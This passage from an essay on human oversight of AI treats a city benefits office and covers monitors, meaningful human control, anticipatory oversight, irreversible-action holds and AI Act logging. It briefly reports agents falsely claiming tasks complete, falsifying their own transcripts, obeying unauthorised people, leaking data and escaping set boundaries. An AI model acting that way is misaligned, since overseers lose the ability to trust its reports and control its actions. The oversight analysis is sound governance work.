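That official has to understand the monitor well enough to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Article 14 does not specify how well overseers must understand a system. The paper is about AI companies, where models now write most of the code, and argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. It proposes an audit in which independent examiners choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain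 it without AI help. If those people can't, work on that piece stops until they can.

A smaller version would suit the benefits office. Once a year, an auditor from outside the office could ask the responsible official which kinds of wrong refusal the monitor tends to miss and why its cut-off is set where it is. The audit would show whether a human being is in charge of the monitor, but a separate test would be needed to show that the monitor works.

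AI companies also need outside checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its own agents, and Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor them.

### A monitor in the benefits office

Suppose the office buys a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 6% false-alarm rate. Each month it flags 135 of the 150 wrong refusals and 51 of the 850 right ones, 186 files in all. The clerks now spend ten minutes on each flagged file instead of two minutes on every file, which takes 31 hours, slightly less than before. If they catch 80% of the errors in those files, they correct 108 wrong refusals, and 42 remain instead of 90.

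The table compares this with the present arrangement and with one in which the monitor reverses refusals on its own. It assumes that clerks wrongly overturn 10% of the correct refusals they review, however long they take.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Wrong refusals left | Wrong awards | People refused without any human looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute review of every refusal | 33 | 90 | 85 | 0 |
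| Ten-minute review of flagged refusals | 31 | 42 | 5 | 814 |
| Monitor reverses every refusal it flags | 0 | 15 | 51 | 814 |

The monitor is clearly better than the present arrangement if we compare only their error rates. It cuts wrong refusals by more than half and almost eliminates wrong awards.

The last row is a bigger problem for defenders of human review. Of the 42 wrong refusals that remain in the second arrangement, the monitor missed 15, and clerks reviewed the other 27 and let them stand. Their review prevents 46 wrong awards but leaves those 27 wrong refusals uncorrected. If a wrong refusal is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrong award, the office would get better results by letting the monitor reverse refusals without the clerks. The case for keeping them would then have to rest on who has the authority to spend public money and who answers for the decision, or on making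 their reviews more accurate. If they caught 90% of the errors in the flagged files, fewer than 30 wrong refusals would remain.

Making the monitor more sensitive by lowering its cut-off helps less. It could then catch 95% of the wrong refusals, but its false-alarm rate would rise to about 12%. Reviewing the roughly 242 files it flagged would take 40 hours, and 36 wrong refusals would remain. The extra nine hours of review would help six households a month.

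These results depend on the monitor's 90% hit rate. At 50%, the new arrangement would leave 90 wrong refusals, the same as the old one. A monitor that performed like the coding classifier in Ji and colleagues' test would be no better than picking files at random. Clerks who spent their 33 hours on 198 random files would catch about 24 wrong refusals and leave 126. The office can measure the hit rate with the seeded files it already uses to test its clerks, as long as the supplier didn't train the monitor on them.

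A high hit rate may not last, either. If a monitor can find 90% of the model's errors, the supplier has a strong incentive to build the same checks into the model. Applicants would benefit, but most of the remaining errors would be ones the monitor can't detect, so its hit rate would fall sharply. The office should retest the monitor after every update to either system.

The 814 people whose refusals the monitor doesn't flag get no human review, and 15 of them are entitled to the money. Their refusals are solely automated, which Article 22 allows only under an exception. A clerk could approve all 814 refusals in the two hours left over each month, but that would allow about nine seconds per file, and no court should accept it as meaningful involvement. One minute per file would bring the total to about 45 hours, and would be enough only for refusals that rest on a single fact. The hit rate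 doesn't determine whether 48 fewer wrong refusals a month could justify leaving 814 people without a human decision, because that is a question about conflicting demands.

If a statute does allow the arrangement, clerks can make better use of the two spare hours by spending ten minutes on each of 12 randomly chosen files that the monitor did not flag. While the monitor works as promised, these samples will contain about one wrong refusal every four or five months. If the hit rate falls to 50%, they will contain about one a month. The samples are too small to measure the hit rate precisely, but a run of errors would be reason for the office to stop relying on the monitor and test it again.

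The monitor will miss some errors because the file contains no sign of them, as when an employer never sent a payslip. A clerk with ten minutes might phone the employer, but only if the monitor flags the case, and nothing in the file would trigger a flag.

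## Establishing meaningful human control when systems act on their own

An AI agent could chase the missing payslip itself by writing to the employer, sending a reminder a week later and checking the tax records before proposing a decision. Some applicants who now receive wrong refusals would then get their money. But the agent would also make choices that never reach a clerk as a proposed decision, such as which employers to chase and how long to wait before closing a file. The benefits office needs some control over those choices, but its clerks can't watch every step.

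The debate on autonomous weapons has dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade, and the definition of meaningful human control it produced also applies to AI agents.

### From weapons to two conditions

Once someone launches an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. A year later, it was a central theme of UN talks. Armed forces commonly required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this far too loose, because the operator has little time and incomplete information, and tends to accept the machine's suggestions.

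In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define meaningful human control using a theory from the philosophy of free will. The theory holds people responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia fails the first requirement if he sees that he ought to go outside to help an injured stranger but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second because the reasons he responds to are someone else's. The paper turns these two requirements into conditions for machines through which people act.

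Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition *tracking*. A system tracks a human reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. It must also track the relevant facts. If a commander has reason to spare children, for example, the weapon must respond to whether children are present. A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

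*Tracing* requires at least a single person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The same problem arises in the benefits office if the software company knows that its model does badly on self-employed people but the official who answers for refusals doesn't.

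Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide shortly before every attack, while others think commanders need only follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that existing procedures achieve it, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place and the training of its operators, on top of an already demanding job.

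Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, since it does what the commander has reason to want. The commander is plainly to blame. The definition helps identify someone who can answer for an attack, but other rules have to forbid it.

### Near and distant reasons

A system can track some of a person's reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between near ("proximal") and distant ("distal") reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed for cars. Near reasons concern the action at hand, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distant reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role, are broader and reach further ahead.

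A driver wants to get home safely and doesn't mind being late. The self-driving car brakes for pedestrians, keeps its distance and merges smoothly, but it chooses an icy hill road because that route is four minutes shorter. Someone who checked each manoeuvre would find nothing wrong, even though the car ignored the driver's plan.

A benefits agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its instructions allow it to close a file whenever a payslip is 30 days late, and it always does. Some people who are entitled to support work for employers who take six weeks to answer a letter, so the agent could follow its instructions and still close the files of people the office exists to pay.

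### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the "relevant" human reasons but doesn't specify whose reasons count, and they need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's unusual interpretation of them. In the benefits office, the legislature's reasons for income support should outrank a manager's wish to clear the queue.

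The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose work Baum and colleagues discuss, argues that a system should track the considerations that really count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the person in charge. This rules out the manager's wish, but if a good reason is a reason for everybody, a system that tracks good reasons isn't under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to a role. A professor, for example, has a duty to make time for her own students that a stranger doesn't have. Their reply works only where somebody has an identifiable role, and they limit their account to such cases.

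### Whether anyone can measure it

A common objection is that nobody can tell when a system meets these conditions. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, also describes it as vague and contested in law. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. This is realistic, but it means somebody has to choose a threshold.

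Tracking is easier to test than the objection implies, because its definition describes an experiment in which the tester changes the reason and sees whether the conduct changes. The benefits office could give its agent 200 test files with late payslips and run them twice, the second time with an added instruction that an employer's delay must not count against the applicant. If the agent closes 60 files in the first run and 58 in the second, it is hardly tracking that reason, whereas a drop from 60 to 5 would mean it is tracking it fairly well. In a third run, the office could change something irrelevant, such as the applicants' surnames, and check that the results stay the same.

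For tracing, the office could use a comprehension audit like the one for machine monitors, and also ask whether the official accepts that they will have to answer for what the agent does.

The objection still has some force. These tests can show that an agent ignores a given reason, but not that it responds to every reason that matters, because they cover only the reasons somebody thought to vary, and distant reasons are often the ones nobody has written down. Two honest officials may also disagree about how many of the 200 files the agent ought to close.

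### The weapons talks and the Pentagon dispute

Governments have not agreed on a rule for autonomous weapons. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in November 2026. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to keep force under meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a tally of nine states that had called for a ban by November 2015, but the two counts are not directly comparable because a binding instrument could be much weaker than a ban.

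The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

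US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Supporters of the word "control" consider "judgment" the weaker term. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon yet have no influence over what it does an hour later.

A dispute over AI models has raised the question of whose reasons count in American courts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

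The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

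The case is about supply-chain security, and the appeals court did not rule on what meaningful human control is. But it shows a tension between the two conditions. A provider's engineers understand a model better than anyone else, so they are natural candidates for tracing. An army, however, might worry that a model that responds to the provider's reasons will not respond to the commander's. A civilian deployer might have the same worry. If the software company can change the benefits agent's behavior overnight, the city's control over the agent depends on what the company does.

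### Why people can't review an agent step by step

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. The overseer has to follow the agent's plan, tool use and past actions, and judge each approval request as an expert would. They also argue that long use of such systems wears down the skills and attention this work requires, on top of the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed.

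If the benefits agent took 20 actions on each of 1,000 files a month, the clerks' 33 hours would have to cover 20,000 actions, or about six seconds each. Approving every letter and database query would take all their time and protect almost nobody.

Even unlimited time would not fully solve the problem, because some failures aren't visible in any single action. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month it had lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A single discount is an ordinary business decision, and a supervisor might well have approved most of the ones Claude gave. Checking the accounts at the end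 of the month reveals the pattern, but only after the money has been lost.

People who work with agents have started to do some of their oversight before the agent begins. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers and all used agents regularly, so other people may well oversee agents less carefully.

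### Anticipatory oversight

Anticipatory oversight starts with setting controls in advance, and Baum and colleagues work out the rest of the method. Their example is an agent that works as a secretary for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the head had to approve each one, the agent would save her little work.

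She begins by writing what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The entries in this table are illustrative, and the last column applies the same scheme to the benefits office.

| Part of the agenda | Secretary agent | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and protect time for research | Collect the evidence each application needs |
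| Limits on authority | May decline meetings, but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group | May write to employers and applicants, but may not refuse a claim |
| Considerations to weigh | Confidentiality, and her duties to her students | An employer's delay is not the applicant's fault |
| Escalation conditions | Ask her about any request from a journalist | Alert a clerk if an applicant reports having no money for food |

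The agent then works on its own within these limits. When an escalation condition applies, it stops and hands the matter to her. Anticipatory oversight therefore still includes human intervention during operation, but she decides in advance which conditions require it.

Suppose that in its first week the agent receives 100 meeting requests and declines 30. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. At the end of the week she sees from the totals that the agent declined 12 of the 20 requests from her students and only 18 of the other 80. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to people who booked earlier. She would never have chosen this, so she revises the agenda to reserve two afternoons for supervision and adds an escalation condition that alerts her if the agent declines more than a third of student requests in a week.

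She could hardly have written that rule at the start, because she had never had to think about it. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen often. They want inspection to reveal expectations the person had not put into words, find cases where the agenda didn't settle which consideration should take priority, and give other people a chance to object. A student who can't get an appointment, for example, may notice the problem before the professor does.

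The method requires three things of the software. It must let people express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, not only as a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can realistically compare with the agenda, which rules out a million separate justifications. And it must deliver revisions to the agent quickly and reliably.

Current systems may not meet these demands. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which live agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as complete when they weren't. They also cite Kilov and colleagues (2025), who found that language models handled tidy ethical puzzles well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts in messy situations. Newer models may do better. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should wait to deploy a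 high-risk agent that can't meet the demands.

It is less clear how the AI Act treats all this. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act does not define an agent. Most agents count as AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that not all are high-risk. For those that are, Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, since a person still monitors the agent and can stop it. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

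Baum and colleagues confine their account to a single person who supervises agents, and say it needs more work before it applies to an institution. In the benefits office, the legislature, the council, the head of the office and the clerks would each supply part of the agenda, and somebody has to decide whose part prevails. A deployer that "substantially modifies" a high-risk system can also take on a provider's duties. It is unsettled whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification, so the city should specify in its contract which changes it may make by itself.

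### Holds on irreversible actions

Inspection is much better at catching recurring mistakes than single disasters. Suppose the secretary agent handles 1,600 items a week and the professor spends an hour reading 60 of them at random. If the agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of items, she has about a 45% chance of seeing an example in any one week and about a 91% chance within four weeks. If it makes one catastrophic mistake, the chance that her sample contains it is below 4%, and even then she would see it only after the damage was done.

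The person overseeing an agent needs a hold on actions that nobody can undo. The agent prepares the action, but the software stops it from taking effect right away. A hold can be a gate, which lasts until a person approves the action, or a switch, which lets the action proceed after a set time unless a person cancels it. A switch is good enough for a slightly awkward email but not for deleting a database, because the person may be asleep when the time runs out.

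Holds are practical only if they are rare. If 2% of the 1,600 items need approval and each takes three minutes, the professor spends just over an hour and a half a week on them. At 20% she would spend 16 hours, and would soon be approving items without reading them.

Deciding what belongs on the list takes thought, because a command can be reversible when its effect isn't. A clerk can reopen a benefits file, for example, but the applicant may already have missed a rent payment. Permitted steps can also add up to harm. Baum and colleagues imagine a version of the secretary agent that forwards an unpublished manuscript six times, each time for a decent reason, until confidential work is circulating widely. A weekly limit on forwards would catch this, but a check on each one might not.

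A hold should also not depend on the agent complying with it. The escape of OpenAI's agents showed that a boundary set in advance is only as effective as its enforcement. Nannini and colleagues discuss enforcing an agent's privileges outside the model that generates its actions. If the benefits agent has no password for the system that issues refusals, it can't refuse a claim even if it misreads its instructions. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself.

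### Building legal limits into agents

The quality of an agenda depends on the person who writes it. A manager under pressure could tell the benefits agent to close every file after 30 days, even though the rules require a reminder first. An agent that tracked the manager's reasons perfectly would carry out the order, just as the weapon carried out the unlawful attack its commander wanted.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to refuse instructions that would break important laws. Such an agent would refuse to close the files and would tell the manager why. *Legal alignment* is a broader research programme that also draws on legal methods, such as those judges use to interpret unclear rules, to guide how AI systems reason. Both approaches put the legislature's reasons ahead of those of the person instructing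 the agent, which seems right for a public office.

An agent has to apply the law to particular facts, which is difficult because law is often vague. A human lawyer can't say for certain whether a two-minute review is "effective" under Article 14. An agent that treated the question as settled would be dangerous, because it might confidently refuse lawful orders or approve unlawful ones. Laws also conflict between jurisdictions. A sensible compromise is to have the agent refuse only clear violations and refer doubtful cases to a person with the authority to decide them.

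Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose placing much of this control outside the agent. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to open a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each agent is listed in a register that links it to one or more identified legal persons. Lawyers and engineers write its authority into a digital legal document, which software checks when the agent tries to act. The document can also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. If the responsible person revokes the authority, the agent loses its power to act.

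For the benefits agent, the document might allow it to write to an employer but prevent it from closing a file for which no reminder has been sent. This would block the manager's order however the agent interpreted it. The register would also help with tracing, because an inspector could find out at once who is responsible for an agent. But it wouldn't establish that this person understands the agent, which the tracing condition requires. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, parties who stay outside the scheme and empirical validation among the limits and open questions. The drafting problem is serious, since somebody must still translate a vague duty into terms that software can apply thousands of times a day.

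### The charge that this is only an illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of documentation, and an organisation can point to a well-written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a list of revisions while the agent behaves much as it would have without them. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and don't claim to have resolved it, but they reply that their method makes the pretence easier to recognise. A real agenda includes reasons as well as a checklist, a real inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the person in charge remains answerable even if she treated the oversight as a formality.

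That reply helps only if somebody checks it, which an auditor could do with a few simple tests. The auditor could change a line of the agenda, rerun a set of old cases and see whether the agent's conduct changes. They could also send the agent a fictitious message that meets an escalation condition, then check whether it reaches a person and what that person does with it. To test the inspector, the auditor could alter a copy of last month's records so that one group of people does much worse than the others, then ask for the usual report and see whether it shows the difference.

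If the revision history shows that the agenda hasn't changed in a year, even though complaints kept arriving, probably nobody is comparing the agenda with the complaints. Frequent revisions prove little on their own, because they may be cosmetic.

The charge applies at least as strongly to having a clerk approve every action. A clerk who approves 20,000 actions at six seconds each signs every one, which looks like more control than a weekly inspection but provides less. Human approval is still necessary for the refusals themselves, where Article 22 usually requires it and the clerk can consider a whole case. For the thousands of steps before a refusal, limits that someone enforces and revises are better protection, provided the office can pass the auditor's tests.

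If the office can't correct the agent's behavior, it should give the agent less to do. Suppose the agent sends reminders correctly in every test but still closes files when the employer is at fault, even after two revisions of the agenda. The office can let the agent write the letters but remove its ability to close files, so that a clerk makes that decision after reading the employer's reply.

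## Keeping records and deciding who answers for harm

When someone loses their home because their benefits claim was wrongly refused, a council committee or a court will want to know what happened and who has to answer for it. The benefits office needs good records to establish what happened. Holding anyone to account also requires a body that can demand an explanation and rules about who must give one.

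### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who owes an explanation, and a forum, which questions and judges it. In the benefits office, the actor might be the head of the office and the forum a committee of the city council.

The consequences for the actor can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as bad publicity. They can also come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish anyone but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. In Bovens' view, the possibility of consequences is essential even if they never follow, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

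Suppose the benefits office published all its logs with the names removed. The office would be transparent, but nobody would have to read the logs, and nobody could make the head of the office explain them. Bovens excludes transparency from his definition for this reason. A committee with no logs would also be weak, because it couldn't check the head's claim that clerks review every refusal carefully.

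With logs, the committee can find out that half of all approvals took less than 40 seconds. It can then ask why, and the head might reply that the budget pays for only 33 hours of review a month. The log shows only how long the approvals took, so the members have to judge for themselves whether the head should have asked for more staff or stopped using the model, and what to do about it.

In this example the council also set the budget, so the committee would be judging a failure that its own members helped cause. A court, an audit office or an ombudsman is better placed to ask about the budget.

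### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The amended text that Osborne Clarke published also requires providers to give authorities access to these logs on a reasoned request. Like the other high-risk duties, these start in December 2027 at the earliest.

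Article 12 lists what the logs are for: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The list does not include explaining a single decision to the person it affected. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. The benefits office could therefore comply with a log that records every output of the model but nothing about what the clerk saw or did.

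Six months can also be too short. If an applicant appeals one month after a refusal and the hearing takes place eight months later, an office that deletes logs after six months will no longer have them for the hearing. The office should keep the record of each refusal until the deadline to appeal has passed and any appeal is over.

The words "under their control" cause a problem when the model runs on the software company's computers, because the company then holds the log of what the model did and the city holds the log of what the clerk did. Unless both logs use the same case number and record the model version, nobody can match them a year later. The city should write these requirements into the contract, along with a deadline for the company to hand over its log.

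A deployer that identifies a "serious incident" faces a stricter deadline and must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The definition includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that led the model to refuse people of one nationality more often could qualify. The office can report such a pattern only if someone can detect it from the office's records.

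This summer's amendments took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into machinery law. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani want the new requirements much sooner, and they want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the machines.

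### The record of one wrong refusal

A record that is useful after something has gone wrong has to cover the person as well as the model. Suppose the rules allow an average monthly income of up to €1,400 over six months. A self-employed applicant earned €900 in five of those months and €2,100 in March, an average of €1,100, so she is entitled to support. The model proposes to refuse her, and a clerk approves the refusal. The record might look like this:

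| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Six monthly income statements | The applicant sent everything the office needed |
| Model version | 4.2, installed on 3 March | Which other applicants the same fault may have affected |
| Output | Refuse, because income of €2,100 exceeds €1,400 | The model compared one month with a limit for the average |
| What the reviewer saw | The March figure, a link to the statements, no warning about irregular earnings | The screen gave the clerk no sign of the error |
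| Time spent | 48 seconds, statements unopened | The clerk relied on the summary |
| Action | Approved | The refusal took effect with human approval |
| Reason | "Income above limit" | The clerk repeated the model's reason |

What the reviewer saw is the hardest entry to produce, because suppliers redesign their screens. Saving a picture of every screen would create a second copy of the applicant's personal data. Storing the screen's version and a list of the fields it displayed is enough for an investigator to rebuild the screen from the case file.

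The record of the refusal makes the clerk look at fault for never opening the statements, but it doesn't show whether the office or the software company was also to blame. Opening six statements and working out the average might take four minutes, and the office allows two. The software company may also have known that its model mishandles irregular earnings. An investigator would have to look for evidence of this in the staffing plan, the company's error reports and the minutes of the meeting that set the two-minute limit.

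The office should therefore also record its management decisions, including who approved the model's settings and who set the review time. Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 26, which lists the deployer's duties, does not require one, but the city can write its own in a few pages.

An office has a motive to alter its records if others will use them to judge it. One precaution is software that can add entries but not change them. Each night, the software can also send the city's auditor a short code calculated from that day's entries. If anybody alters an entry later, the code will no longer match the entries. For an AI agent, software outside the agent should write the log. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so an agent's own account of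 its work is not enough.

### Privacy and the surveillance of staff

Detailed logs can harm the people they describe. The office would create 12,000 records of refusals a year, many with information about income, household and perhaps health. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. If the log times every review, a manager could also use it to rank the clerks by speed. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, warns that employers can use workplace surveillance to harass or exploit staff. Ranking the clerks would also undermine the reviews, because clerks who know that their manager ranks them by speed will approve refusals faster.

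Data minimisation allows logging but requires a reason for each item. Each of the seven items in the table helps answer a question that an appeal body might ask. Keystrokes, webcam images and eye movements would reveal more about the clerk's attention, but an office can use seeded errors to test whether its clerks are attentive. The log can point to documents in the case file instead of copying them.

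The clerks' names are harder to handle. After the Amsterdam ruling against Uber, an organisation needs evidence of what its reviewers contributed, and an appeal body may want to question the clerk. The office could store a code in place of each name and give the key to someone outside the clerks' management line, such as the data protection officer. Managers would see times and override rates for the whole office, and could ask for a name only with a specific reason, such as a complaint or a clerk code with hundreds of three-second approvals. With ten clerks, colleagues may still guess who is who. A written agreement with staff representatives not to use review times for pay or speed targets would protect the clerks better than the code.

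The log can also help clerks. The record above is the best evidence a clerk could have that the screen was misleading and the time too short. Clerks should have access to their own records, because otherwise only the employer can choose which entries to bring up.

If the office deleted everything once the time for appeals had passed, and two years later the company discovered the fault in version 4.2, the office could no longer tell whom to compensate. It could reduce this risk by keeping just the case number, the model version and the ground for refusal for longer. It could then find everyone whom version 4.2 refused because of income, provided the case files still exist.

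### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Even a complete record may not identify anyone at fault. When a machine that has learned its behaviour causes harm, there may be nobody who had both the control and the knowledge that moral responsibility requires. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

The refusal in the table isn't a true gap, because the company could have tested its model on irregular earnings and the city could have allowed more time. Several people share these failures and can blame one another, but an investigator with good records can work out who was responsible for what. A true gap arises only when everyone did their job. For example, an employer might report someone else's earnings under the applicant's name, and no reasonable check would reveal it.

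Organisations under pressure to name someone responsible for harm often choose the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who is held responsible for failures they could not have prevented.

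After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver deserved some blame, but seems to have received far too large a share of it. Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's system was in control.

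The benefits office can recognise this problem before anything goes wrong, because it has tested how well its clerks catch errors. If clerks catch 40% of wrong refusals under normal conditions, a clerk who misses one has done what clerks there usually do. Disciplining that clerk for one of the 90 misses in a month would be close to picking a name at random. The person who saw the 40% figure and kept the arrangement made the decision that let those 90 refusals through. Discipline may be fair, however, for a clerk who approves files in three seconds when colleagues take two minutes.

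### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues propose closing true gaps with an idea from their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. They distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. Someone who is answerable owes others an explanation and a justification. Under *strict moral answerability*, a person whose role includes guarding against a type of harm owes both even if the harm was nobody's fault. The word "strict" comes from law, where strict liability doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

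On this view, the head of the benefits office owes an answer to the applicant with the false earnings report, because the head's role includes preventing wrong refusals. The head might show that the office checked what it reasonably could, or admit that a check was missing but explain why nobody could have known it was needed. If neither answer holds up, blame becomes appropriate. The applicant is owed an answer even if the log is lost and the office can't reconstruct what the model did.

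The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to prevent. If nobody could have foreseen the false report, the head had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the head did have an earlier opportunity to take precautions against wrong refusals in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm, even if the particular case is unexpected.

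Kiener's reply also helps the clerk. A clerk who can't change the time limit, the screen or the settings had little opportunity to take precautions, so the people who could change them are mainly answerable for the harm. But the reply depends on how broadly each role is defined. Almost any harm seems like one that an earlier precaution might have prevented, so a broad definition of the head's role would make the head answerable for every mistake an employer makes. The office's accountability framework should therefore list the harms that each role has to guard against.

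A more practical worry is that answerability without fault demands very little of officials, who could give a polite explanation after every wrong refusal and change nothing. By Bovens' standard, this would count as accountability only if somebody could judge the explanation and impose consequences if it was poor. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest a decision only if they have recognised standing and the resources to do it. They also leave compensation to liability law.

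According to Baum and colleagues, one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so the city and the software company can each be fully answerable for the same refusal. They leave deployments with several people in charge for later work, but a sensible rule for the benefits office is that the city answers to the applicant first and then takes up the matter with the company. That way, she doesn't have to work out whose software failed before anyone will talk to her. Australia's Robodebt scheme put a similar burden on people on benefits. Constantino describes how they had to prove that they hadn't been overpaid, until a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

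### What liability law covers

Liability law decides who pays for harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Nannini and colleagues list the directive among the laws that providers of AI agents must follow alongside the AI Act.

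A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the truck in the forklift example had hit and injured the colleague, the absence of a log would have protected the manufacturer less than before.

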